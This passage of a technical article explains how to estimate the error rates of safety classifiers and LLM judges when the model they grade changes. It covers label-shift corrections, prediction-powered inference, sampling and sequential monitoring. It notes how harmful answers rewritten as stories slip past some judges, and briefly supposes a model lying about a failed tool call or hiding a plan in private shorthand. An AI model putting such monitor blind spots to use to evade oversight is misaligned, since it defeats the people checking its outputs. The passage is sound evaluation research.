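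*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes another weakness of such monitors. Standard versions rank each new score among all the scores so far. After a shift, the new scores gradually accumulate in that comparison group, so later ones start to look typical. The remedy is to compare every score with a fixed reference set and apply a penalty for the uncertainty in that set.

### Correcting for a change in class shares

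If only the share of each class has changed, there is a much simpler method. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate the new shares from the classifier's own predictions. With two classes, let π be the true share of harmful outputs and r the share that the classifier flags. The flags consist of harmful outputs that the classifier catches and harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

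r = π · (1 − FNR) + (1 − π) · FPR

where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates from validation. Solving for π gives

π = (r − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

In the earlier table on label shift, the classifier missed 20% of harmful answers, flagged 5% of harmless ones, and flagged 6.5% of the new model's answers. The estimated share of harmful answers is therefore π = (0.065 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.2 − 0.05) = 0.015 / 0.75 = 2%, which is the true rate. The overall error is then 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 5% = 5.3%.

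With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives a set of linear equations. They have a unique solution if the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier gives each label to examples of each true class, is invertible. The classifier can be biased and badly calibrated, as long as it mislabels examples of each class at the same rates in the new data as in the validation data.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the two-class formula for language-model judges, with π as the share of correct answers. The formula comes from epidemiology, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

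Its weak point is the assumption that the classifier's error rates are the same for both models. If the false positive rate on the new model's answers were 7% instead of 5%, the classifier would flag 8.46% of them. The formula would then give 4.6%, more than twice the true rate of harm. Any mismatch has a larger effect when the classifier is weak, because the formula divides by 1 − FNR − FPR. This denominator is 0.75 here, but it is close to zero for a classifier that is barely better than guessing.

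Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this denominator, known as Youden's J, for two judges. The judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
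| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The differences between the two models could be chance in mathematics but were too large for that in biology, where someone who validated either judge on Qwen's answers would have badly overestimated how well it graded Gemma's. In one biology comparison, using the same correction for both models led to a high-confidence but wrong conclusion about which was better. In some of Fiedler's simulations, a shared correction also gave a worse comparison than the judge's raw grades.

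Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before sharing a correction across models. But that requires labels for each model, so sharing the correction saves much less labeling.

### Thresholding the classifier's confidence

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes average thresholded confidence, a method that needs no weights and is easy to run. If a classifier was wrong on 8% of the reference outputs, the method sets a confidence threshold that 8% of those outputs fall below. It then applies the same threshold to the new outputs. If 15% of them fall below it, the estimated error rate on the new outputs is 15%.

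The method doesn't assume that every output below the threshold is wrong and every output above it is right. It assumes that the two kinds of exception balance. On the reference outputs they balance by construction, as in the first column of numbers here:

| Per 1,000 outputs | Reference | New, exceptions balance | New, confident mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold, wrong | 50 | 100 | 100 |
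| Below the threshold, right | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Above the threshold, wrong | 30 | 50 | 200 |
| Above the threshold, right | 890 | 800 | 650 |
| Estimated error | 8% | 15% | 15% |
| True error | 8% | 15% | 30% |

In the last column, the new model often writes text that the classifier misjudges with high confidence. These mistakes are above the threshold, so they don't affect the estimate, and the true error is twice the estimate. The guard model that passed a lie about a failed function call would make this kind of mistake.

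Garg and colleagues compared their method with several others on images and text. One alternative takes the classifier's average confidence as its accuracy. Another applies importance weights computed from the classifier's confidence alone, and a third measures how often two classifiers disagree. These are some of the average gaps between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points:

| New data | Average confidence | Importance weights | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
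|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Online comments | 11.0 | 10.8 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Altered or re-collected images of familiar kinds of animal | 10.5 | 11.1 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| Images of new kinds of animal in the same classes | 26.1 | 27.0 | 23.5 | 14.5 |

Thresholded confidence gave the most accurate estimates in all four rows, usually by a wide margin. Whether it is accurate enough depends on the use. The online comment classifier is the closest of these to a safety classifier because it looks for toxicity, and its estimates were off by 7.1 points on average. An error that large could hide a rise in a classifier's error rate from 8% to about 15%. The last row is the most worrying for someone grading a new model, because a new model is likely to produce new kinds of answer within the old classes.

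The researchers also analyse a simplified problem in which a classifier relies partly on a genuine feature and partly on a misleading one. The estimate stays correct if the only change is that the misleading feature becomes more or less common, but the method can overestimate accuracy if the genuine feature is weaker in the new examples, making them harder to classify.

Language-model judges add a difficulty because many give only a label. A user can ask the judge for its confidence, but a judge that answers in round numbers may give most outputs the same number, and then no threshold leaves exactly 8% of outputs below it. The stated confidence can also be inaccurate. When Afrin and Shihab tested eight small open judges on new tasks, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 for a correct answer, 0 for an incorrect one) was 0.414, worse than the 0.25 that always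 answering 0.5 would have given.

Confidence thresholds can also fail to transfer between datasets. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which a language model answers a question only if a score based on its uncertainty passes a threshold, chosen to keep the error rate below a limit. With thresholds fitted on one set of multiple-choice questions, a Llama model answered 28.8% of another set, and Qwen and Gemma models answered none. The Llama model answered 69.5% when its threshold was fitted on that second set. These models were answering questions, not grading, and the transferred thresholds were too strict rather than too lenient, but a threshold that shifts this much would also make an estimated error rate wrong.

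More recent work still uses thresholds. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines two models' predictions and then thresholds the result, on the grounds that deciding whether a label is right is easier than estimating an exact probability.

### Agreement between classifiers

Garg and colleagues took the disagreement method from Jiang and colleagues (2021). The method is to train two classifiers on the same data with different random choices, then use their rate of disagreement on the new outputs as an estimate of the error rate.

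The rate at which two randomly chosen classifiers disagree matches the error rate of a single one if the classifiers are calibrated as a group. Suppose 70% of the classifiers would call a text harmful. Calibration means that 70% of such texts are harmful. Two randomly chosen classifiers disagree on such a text with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. A single one is wrong if it calls a harmless text harmful or a harmful text harmless, which has probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%.

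But if all the classifiers call a harmful text safe, they don't disagree about it, so the estimated error is zero. The method therefore needs the group to be calibrated on the new outputs, which nobody can check without labels. On the product reviews and online comments in the table above, the method's estimates were off by 17 to 18 points.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses a collection of neural networks and a weaker assumption. Plotting each network's accuracy on the new data against its accuracy on the old data often gives points close to a line. When it does, the rates at which pairs of networks agree also tend to lie on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so one can fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the old. If the fitted line is new = 1.5 × old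 − 0.55, a network that was right on 92% of the old data should be right on about 83% of the new.

"Agreement-on-the-Line" reports the pattern across many networks and datasets but does not claim that it is universal. As a safeguard, a user can check whether the agreement rates form a line, but needs labels to check whether accuracy follows the same line on the new outputs.

An older method from research on human annotators can be used for judges that were not trained together. It estimates each annotator's reliability from the pattern of disagreements, and *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) traces it to Dawid and Skene in 1979. In the simplest case, there are two classes, every judge has the same accuracy a on both, and the judges make mistakes independently. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability a² + (1 − a)². If they agree on 82% of outputs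 and do better than chance, a must be 0.9.

Independence is a strong assumption for language models, which can agree and still be wrong. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), average agreement between judges rose from 79.1% to 92.6% when they no longer saw the correct answers, because the change in prompt made their verdicts more similar. Later methods try to model shared biases, but they need assumptions about the form of those biases.

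### Training classifiers to disagree

In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) train classifiers to disagree instead of waiting for them to do so. Their test, Detectron, uses this to gauge how much the training data constrain the labels of the new items. If the constraint is tight, a classifier cannot change its labels on the new items without also doing worse on the old ones. If it can change them freely, the original classifier's labels on the new items are more or less arbitrary.

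The test works as follows:

1. Take the original classifier and train a copy to keep giving the correct labels on the training data while giving different labels from the original on a small batch of new items. With n new items, each disagreement counts only 1/(n + 1) as much as one correct label, so even disagreeing on the whole batch is not worth a single extra mistake.
2. Remove the items on which the copy disagrees, train another copy on the rest, and continue for up to five copies. Record the share of items on which at least one copy disagreed.
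3. Repeat the procedure 100 times with batches of held-out reference items in place of the new ones, to see how much disagreement is normal.
4. Report a harmful shift if the disagreement on the new batch exceeds 95% of those values.

A variant compares how uncertain the copies are as a group, and it was usually at least as sensitive. With 10 new items, it detected a change of hospital in images of tissue samples 97% of the time, compared with 42% for the best earlier method. The rates were 45% and 15% for tabular data on heart disease, and 35% and 33% for CIFAR-10.1, a re-collected version of the CIFAR-10 photographs. With 50 items, the variant detected each of the three shifts at least 92% of the time, while tests on the classifier's own probabilities, which did best in Rabanser and colleagues' comparison, detected them 12% to 87% of the time.

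All three shifts lowered the classifier's accuracy, so the results are good evidence that Detectron detects harmful shifts from few examples, but they don't show whether it also flags harmless ones. The accompanying theorem establishes only that a shift has occurred, not that it is harmful. Detectron also gives a yes-or-no answer instead of an error rate, though the disagreement rate tends to rise with the share of misclassified items.

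Language models could easily cause false alarms here. In the "Certainly!" example, a flexible classifier can learn to reverse its label whenever that word appears. This doesn't hurt its performance on the reference data, so Detectron would probably report a harmful shift even if the word doesn't affect the original classifier's labels. Ginsberg and colleagues limit the training to reduce this kind of overfitting, but a single word that always marks the new text is easy to learn. The test may then be little more informative than a separator. It also requires training new versions of the classifier, which users can't do with a judge they can only prompt.

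### Two worlds with the same unlabelled outputs

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can avoid assumptions of this sort. Two hypothetical worlds, A and B, have the same reference outputs with the same labels, and in both the new model writes the same texts in the same proportions. The worlds differ only in the correct labels of some of the new texts. The chance that text x is harmful is a(x) in world A and b(x) in world B.

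Every estimation method starts from the classifier, the labelled reference outputs and the unlabelled new outputs. All three are the same in both worlds, so the method gives the same estimate in each.

The true error rates can differ, however. Take a classifier that says "safe" wherever a(x) is larger than b(x), and "harmful" wherever it is smaller. When it says "safe", it is wrong with probability a(x) in world A and b(x) in world B, so its error is higher in A by a(x) − b(x). When it says "harmful", it is wrong with probability 1 − a(x) in A and 1 − b(x) in B, so its error is higher in A by b(x) − a(x). Adding up over all the new texts gives

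error in A − error in B = Σ q(x) · |a(x) − b(x)|

This is greater than zero whenever the worlds differ on texts that the new model writes. If 20% of the new outputs have opposite labels in the two worlds, the error rates are 20 points apart, and the estimate is off by at least 10 points in one world. More unlabelled text doesn't help, because the text would be the same in both worlds.

So a method can work for every classifier only if its assumptions leave a single possible set of label probabilities for the new texts. Anyone who knew those probabilities could build the best possible classifier, which is why Garg and colleagues say that estimating accuracy is, in general, as hard as finding the best classifier. For a particular classifier, different possible sets of probabilities might give the same accuracy, but its users couldn't know that without labels. Afrin and Shihab prove a similar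 result for correcting a judge's probabilities. For some pairs of situations that look the same without labels, every procedure leaves a calibration error of at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

The same text can have two correct labels when the label depends on facts outside the text, as with the earlier claim that all tests pass. More often, each text has one correct label under the rubric, but nobody has read the text yet. For example, if the reference outputs contain nothing like a certain private shorthand, they are compatible with the shorthand being harmless and with it concealing a plan. Even the assumption of covariate shift doesn't determine which is true, because it carries over only the labels of texts that the reference data contain.

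Two reasonable assumptions can also give different answers from the same data. Suppose half the reference outputs are harmful, 80% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones are stories, and the classifier flags every story. Stories then make up 45% of the reference outputs. Suppose also that they make up 17% of the new model's outputs.

- **Under covariate shift,** the error rate within each genre stays the same. It is 11.1% for stories and 18.2% for other answers, so the new error rate is 0.17 × 11.1% + 0.83 × 18.2% = 17%.
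- **Under label shift,** the classifier still misses 20% of harmful outputs and flags 10% of harmless ones. The formula gives a harmful share of (0.17 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 10%, so the new error rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 10% = 11%.

Unlabelled data can sometimes rule an assumption out. If the classifier with a 5% false positive rate flagged only 3% of a large batch, the label-shift formula would give a negative share of harmful outputs, so at least one of the classifier's error rates must have changed. But a plausible estimate, such as 2% harmful, doesn't confirm the assumption, since other combinations of error rates and harmful share could produce the same number of flags.

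*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) applies this concern to language-model judges. Its method estimates how a judge's scores relate to the true outcomes, then uses that relation for other models. The relation can break when the model changes, so the method tests whether it still holds. If Garg and colleagues' argument is right, such a test needs at least some true outcomes from the new model. Even a few dozen labelled outputs could distinguish world A from world B if the two differ on a fifth of the texts.

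## The case for labelling a sample of the new outputs

Those who think that nothing replaces labels would validate the classifier again on every new model. They have people label a random sample of the new outputs, then count the classifier's mistakes. The resulting estimate is valid whatever changed between the models, as long as the sample is random and the labels are correct. Detectors may help people choose what to label, but on this view they can't show that the old error rates still hold.

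A small sample is often enough to estimate the overall error rate. In the storytelling example, the classifier is wrong on 7.5% of the old model's answers and 20% of the new model's. People labelling a random 100 of the new answers would find about 20 mistakes, compared with the 7 or 8 expected at the old rate. If the error rate were still 7.5%, a sample would contain that many mistakes less than once in a thousand times. At a minute per answer, the labelling takes under two hours, and nobody has to guess beforehand that genre matters.

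### Rare failures need many labels

The false negative rate, or miss rate, takes more work to estimate because only harmful outputs provide evidence about it. Suppose people find 300 harmful outputs, all of which the classifier flagged. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of this result is (1 − m)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when m is about 1%. So we can say with 95% confidence that the classifier misses at most about 1% of harmful outputs.

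As a general shortcut, if there are no failures in n cases, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has had no deaths in 50 operations could still have a true death rate as high as 6%.

Finding 300 harmful outputs takes the most time. If 1% of a model's outputs are harmful, a random sample needs about 30,000 outputs to contain 300, and reading them at one per minute takes 500 hours. Smaller samples leave the miss rate uncertain. In Zhang and Coston's main new sample, the judge missed all three inaccurate explanations, which is compatible with any miss rate above about 30%.

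The labelled sample should include outputs that the classifier did not flag, because all of its misses are among them. Labelling only the flagged outputs would take less work, since harmful outputs are more common there, but it would not reveal the miss rate. In the earlier table on label shift, the classifier flags 650 of 10,000 outputs from the new model, and 160 of those 650 are harmful. Labelling all 650 would show that about a quarter of the flags are right. The result would be the same whether the classifier had missed 40 other harmful outputs (a miss rate of 20%) or 400 (71%).

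Somebody therefore has to read unflagged outputs too. Suppose people label 300 of the 9,350 unflagged outputs and find nothing harmful. The 1% limit now applies to the share of unflagged outputs that are harmful, so there could be as many as about 93 among them. With 160 caught and 93 missed, the miss rate would be 37%. This result is therefore weak evidence of a low miss rate, although finding no misses among 300 harmful outputs would be strong evidence.

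### Correcting the flagged share

The label-shift formula given earlier, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses the flagged share and the classifier's error rates to estimate how common harmful outputs are. Measuring those error rates on labelled outputs of the new model removes the need to assume that the old rates still apply. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* likewise requires accuracy estimates for a medical test to be unbiased "for the given application".

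If the classifier flags 10% of the new outputs, misses 12% of the harmful ones and has a false positive rate of 5%, the true rate is (0.10 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.12 − 0.05) = 6.0%. Other error rates change the answer as follows:

| Share of harmful outputs missed | 3% false positives | 5% false positives | 8% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 8.2% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| 36% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 3.6% |

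Tripling the miss rate raises the answer by less than half. Changing the false positive rate by a few percentage points affects it more, because nearly all the outputs are harmless and each of those could be falsely flagged. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for rare violations of a platform's rules. It adds that error rates from a validation set collected for convenience can mislead if, for example, the riskiest content is also the hardest to label.

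The correction also can't recover information that the classifier never provides. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught about a fifth of the defects in conversations where agents carry out transactions. On one set of conversations the judge flagged nothing, so there was nothing to correct. If such a judge flagged one output in ten, the true defect rate would be between 29% and 56%. The paper gives that range only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, partly because it measured the judge's recall over patterns of defect, while the formula needs recall for single turns.

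Estimating the classifier's error rates from a sample adds uncertainty to the corrected rate. Suppose people label 200 harmless and 50 harmful outputs and find a false positive rate of 5% and a miss rate of 12%. If the classifier flags 10% of a very large batch, the corrected rate is 6.0%, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. Nearly all of that error comes from uncertainty in the false positive rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a rule for dividing the labels between the two classes after a pilot of about ten labels in each. In this example, the rule calls for labelling nearly six harmless outputs for every harmful one, which is convenient when harmful outputs are hard to find.

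But ignoring the classifier gives a slightly more precise estimate in this case. If people labelled 250 randomly chosen outputs and counted the harmful ones, the standard error would be 1.5 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* works out when using human labels to correct a judge's estimate is more precise than using the same number of labels directly. If half the answers are correct and the judge is equally accurate on both classes, it has to be right at least 85% of the time. By the same formula, the requirement rises to 93% when one class makes up a tenth of the outputs and 98% when it makes up a fiftieth. None of seven judges tested on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

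### Combining human and machine labels

Choosing between the classifier and the labels is unnecessary, because one estimate can use both. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the classifier's verdicts on a large unlabelled set and use a small labelled sample to measure how far off they are:

estimate = F_all + (H − F_sample)

F_all is the share of the large set that the classifier flags, F_sample is the share of the labelled sample that it flags, and H is the share of that sample that people call harmful. The term in brackets, called the rectifier, removes the classifier's bias. The estimate is right on average however bad the classifier is, as long as the labelled outputs are a random sample of the same population.

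A poor classifier can still make the estimate noisier. *PPI++* (2023) notes that inaccurate predictions can give wider intervals than the labels alone. Its remedy is a weight λ that sets how much the classifier's verdicts count:

estimate = H + λ · (F_all − F_sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and λ = 0 gives the human count alone. Suppose people label 500 random outputs and call 40 of them harmful. The classifier flags 50 of the 500, including 32 of the 40 harmful ones, and it flags 11% of another 10,000 outputs.

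| Method | Estimated share harmful | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only (λ = 0) | 8.0% | 1.2 points |
| Original method (λ = 1) | 9.0% | 1.1 points |
| Best weight (λ = 0.59) | 8.6% | 0.9 points |

With the best weight, 500 labels are as informative as about 900 would be without the classifier.

The classifier saves fewer labels when harm is rare. In the earlier table on label shift, 2% of the new model's outputs are harmful and the classifier is wrong on 5.3%. In that case, the original method's estimate would have about two and a half times the variance of an estimate from the human labels alone. With the best weight, the variance would be only 18% lower than with human labels alone, so 1,000 labels would give about the same precision as 1,220 labels without the classifier.

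The labelled sample must also come from the new model. With labels from the old model in that table, H is 30% and F_sample is 27.5%. The classifier flags 6.5% of the new outputs, so the original method gives 6.5 + 30 − 27.5 = 9%, against a true rate of 2%. The older Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct rate here because only the class shares have changed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* prefers it for this reason.

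Fiedler prefers PPI++, the newer method, because a judge's error rates may differ between models. In the biology comparison described earlier, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made Gemma look 33 points worse under one judge and 22 points worse under the other. PPI++, using human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points, and three of its four 95% intervals excluded the true difference. Fiedler advises seriously doubting any estimate from judges this weak. A labelled sample that was unrepresentative by chance may also have contributed to the error, because PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human labels when the judge is poor.

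### Using a detector to choose what to label

People can label a larger share of the outputs that a detector marks as unfamiliar without biasing the estimated error rate, if they also label some familiar ones and weight the results. Suppose a detector marks 1,000 of 10,000 new outputs as unfamiliar. People label 200 of those and 200 of the rest, and find that the classifier is wrong on 40% of the first group and 5% of the second. Pooling all 400 labels gives an error rate of 22.5%, which is far too high because half the sample comes from a tenth of the outputs. Weighting each group by its share of the 10,000 outputs gives 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%.

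This is stratified sampling, and the groups are called strata. The weights are correct even if the detector is useless, since they depend only on the size of each stratum. Whether the estimate becomes more precise depends on how people divide the labels:

| How people use 400 labels | Standard error of the overall error rate |
|---|---|
| At random from all outputs | 1.4 points |
| 200 unfamiliar, 200 familiar | 1.4 points |
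| 80 unfamiliar, 320 familiar | 1.2 points |
| 400 unfamiliar | no estimate possible |

The third row uses Neyman allocation, which gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its errors. The gain is modest, and most labels still go to outputs that look ordinary. An equal split is worthwhile for someone who mainly wants to know how well the classifier does on unfamiliar text, because it reduces the standard error of that estimate from nearly 8 points to 3.5.

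Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) also combine strata with prediction-powered inference in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*. They fix the strata in advance and choose a separate λ for each. A judge may be good at checking an answer about the capital of France and bad at assessing advice on cooking a hamburger, so its verdicts should count for more on the first kind of question. They prove that for averages, with large samples, using separate values of λ is at least as precise as using one throughout.

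Other methods choose outputs one by one. *Active Testing* (2021) notes that this creates a selection bias, which weights must again remove. In the simplest version, an output with a one in fifty chance of selection counts fifty times. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) and *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) adapt the idea to language models. Random samples of a language model's outputs give unbiased estimates, but these are noisy when few outputs can be labelled.

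Strata also help with rare harms, but only to a limited extent. Suppose 300 of 30,000 outputs are harmful and a detector puts 240 of them among its 3,000 highest scores. People label those 3,000 and a random 1,000 of the other 27,000, so they label 4,000 outputs instead of 30,000. They would expect to find about two harmful outputs in the random sample. If they find two, there are probably about 54 among the 27,000, but a 95% interval runs from 7 to 195. If the classifier caught all 240 in the high-scoring group and missed both in the sample, its miss rate could be anywhere from 3% to 45%. Most of the uncertainty is about the outputs with lower detector scores, and only labelling more of them would reduce it.

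### Tracking the error rate as labels arrive

In a live product, labels may come in gradually, for instance from a reviewer who grades 50 random outputs a day. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test for this situation. It flags a shift only if the shift makes the classifier noticeably worse.

The test computes an upper bound on the error rate in validation and a lower bound on the error rate since then. The lower bound is a confidence sequence, so it has at most a small chance of ever being wrong, however often people check it. The test raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

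Suppose the classifier was wrong on 7.5% of 1,000 reference outputs. Allowing 2.5 points for sampling error puts the upper bound on the reference error rate at 10%. Podkopaev and Ramdas found about the same allowance for a sample of this size in their simulations. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm goes off when the lower bound on the new error rate passes 15%. If the new error rate is 20%, the lower end of an ordinary 95% interval reaches 15% after about 250 labels. An interval that holds at every moment is wider, so the alarm would usually take longer.

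In one experiment, an image network classified handwritten digits that were blurred, crossed by zigzags or shifted to one side. Only the shifted digits consistently set off the alarm, although they look the least damaged to a person. A two-sample test with enough images would probably have detected a difference in all three cases. The alarm also comes sooner when the error rate rises more. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows this for the expected delay of a related method.

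When conditions may keep changing, the test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long period of low error can hide a recent increase. If the classifier was wrong on 5% of the first 1,000 labelled outputs and 25% of those after that, the average takes another 1,000 labels to reach 15%. People who know the model has changed should restart the count.

### Who provides the labels

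All these methods treat the human labels as correct. That is reasonable when people are labelling insults, but less so when they are labelling a proof, a long piece of software or a plan for a laboratory experiment. Random mistakes by the labellers make a good classifier look worse. If the classifier is wrong on 2% of outputs and the labellers are independently wrong on 5%, the two will disagree on 6.8%. Shared mistakes are more dangerous because they hide the classifier's errors. If fluent writing leads both the classifier and the labeller to accept a false proof as valid, the audit counts the classifier as correct.

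Sampling can make careful labelling affordable. A team that can't pay specialists to spend an hour on each of 10,000 outputs might be able to pay for 200. Labellers can also check some outputs by better means than reading, such as running the code or comparing a claim with the log of what the model did. Neither approach helps when no available expert can judge the output. In that case, a larger sample only measures agreement with the labellers more precisely.

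Another model could label the outputs for much less money, but it may make the same mistakes as the classifier. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 20% of the new outputs and a second model disagrees with it on only 5%. Treating the second model's labels as the truth would give an error rate of 5%. If people also label 200 of the outputs, they will find about 40 mistakes, while the second model will find about 10 in the same sample. Prediction-powered inference adds this difference of 15 percentage points to the 5% estimate, giving about 20%. The second model's mistakes then make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

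Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, apply this to Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. At each step, their monitor uses many labels from a model and a few from people. They prove that the limit on false alarms holds no matter how poor the model's labels are, whereas monitors with no human labels need assumptions that are hard to verify. Better model labels make true alarms come sooner. Zhang and colleagues report that their monitor detected shifts earlier than human labels alone did, including in a test where a language model served as the judge.

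### What evaluators report

Published evaluations often skip this work. According to Fiedler, studies that use language-model judges routinely report the judges' raw scores as the quality of the model being graded, with no correction or confidence interval. Fiedler also cites guidance from Microsoft and from LangChain, a company that makes tools for building applications on language models. Both recommend running the judge again on the same human-labelled data when the judge changes. Their guidance does not cover what to do when the judge stays the same and the model it grades is new.

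Fiedler wants researchers to report whether they corrected the scores, how many labels they used, and whether those labels came from each model's outputs or were shared across models. They should also report the judge's error rates with confidence intervals, and make weaker claims when those rates are poor or differ between models.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, comes close to this standard. It used GPT-5.4 to decide whether items from different reviewers were similar, across 65,704 pairs. On 164 pairs labelled by people, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones and wrongly matched 3 of the 94 others. The study corrected its results with the Rogan–Gladen formula and included the uncertainty in both error rates in its intervals. It notes that the correction assumes the same error rates for all 65,704 pairs. With only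 three false positives, the overall false positive rate could be from under 1% to about 9%, so 164 labels are far too few to check whether the rate differs between kinds of pair.

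## Does unfamiliar text make the classifier wrong?

Labelling a random sample shows how often a classifier is wrong on a new model's outputs, but people have to repeat the work for every release. A detector that measures how much outputs differ from the reference outputs could save some of that work if the classifier makes more mistakes on outputs that differ more. Supporters of detectors assume it does. Critics reply that two models nearly always write differently and that most differences don't affect the classifier, so a detector will mostly raise false alarms.

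Even a weak link between unfamiliarity and error can be useful. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 1,000 of 10,000 new outputs, and reviewers have time to read 1,000. A random 1,000 would contain about 100 of the mistakes. If reviewers instead read the 1,000 outputs that a detector flags as most unfamiliar, and the classifier is wrong on 25% of those, they find 250. Three-quarters of the flags are false alarms, but reviewers still find two and a half times as many mistakes. If the classifier is wrong on only 10% of the flagged outputs, the detector is no better than random sampling. It can also be worse, as the Mahalanobis distance was on the harmless Swahili conversations in MOOD.

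### Changing the style and keeping the meaning

The cleanest evidence comes from an experiment that changed the style of answers but not their content. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 chatbot answers, half of which had been labelled harmful by a majority of three people. A language model rewrote each answer as a bulleted list, as formal news and as a story, with instructions to keep the meaning and keywords. A person then labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched for every list, every story and 99% of the news versions. Any change in a judge's accuracy was therefore probably due to the style.

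The table gives the number of harmful answers that each judge missed, followed by the number of harmless ones that it flagged, out of 50 each:

| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 / 11 | 7 / 8 | 12 / 10 | 18 / 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 / 5 | 24 / 5 | 26 / 4 | 35 / 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 / 6 | 1 / 6 | 2 / 8 | 1 / 9 |
| WildGuard | 1 / 6 | 1 / 5 | 1 / 5 | 6 / 3 |

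The HarmBench classifier's false negative rate rose from 12% to 36% when it graded the same 50 harmful answers in story form, so at least 12 verdicts changed from harmful to safe. If style made no difference, 12 changed verdicts would all go the same way only about once in 2,000 tries. The size of the effect is much less certain, because 18 misses out of 50 are compatible with a rate anywhere from 24% to 50%. WildGuard's rise from 1 miss to 6 could be due to chance.

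Bullet points raised the accuracy of all four judges by one or two answers in 100. This fits the idea that unfamiliarity causes errors, because lists are common in chatbot answers and stories are an unusual way to give instructions. (The original answer that Eiras and colleagues print as an example already contains a numbered list.) But they didn't measure how far each version was from the judges' reference outputs, and three styles are too few to establish a trend.

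Llama Guard's results are the main difficulty for that idea. It missed no more harmful answers in story form than in their original form, even though the same stories misled the HarmBench classifier. A distance computed from a general text embedding would give each story the same score for both judges, so it might predict one judge's errors but can't predict both. A distance computed from each judge's own activations and reference outputs could differ between the judges, and might predict their errors better.

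The stories also made three of the judges more lenient overall. The HarmBench classifier missed 12 more harmful answers but wrongly flagged 4 fewer harmless ones. In this sample, where half the answers are harmful, its accuracy fell from 83% to 75%. If only 2% of a model's answers were harmful, the same false positive and false negative rates would make the overall error rate fall from 21.8% to 14.4%, even though the false negative rate tripled. Whether the change of style counts as a harmful shift therefore depends on which error rate people care about.

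### Changing the model that wrote the answers

A rewritten answer is only a substitute for a new model's answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the audit described earlier, used real models' answers to 100 harmful requests. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy there ranged from 45% on Llama's answers to 58% on Gemma's.

The labelling seems sound. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers and hired people, who first took a quiz of ten examples, to label another 4,272. The labels ran from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed on harmful or harmless in 95% of cases. The two sets of labels add up to the 6,642 given in the abstract, so the figure of 6,442 elsewhere in the paper appears to be a slip. The paper also swaps two percentages. The 1,437 harmful answers are 22% of the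 total, and the 5,205 harmless ones are 78%.

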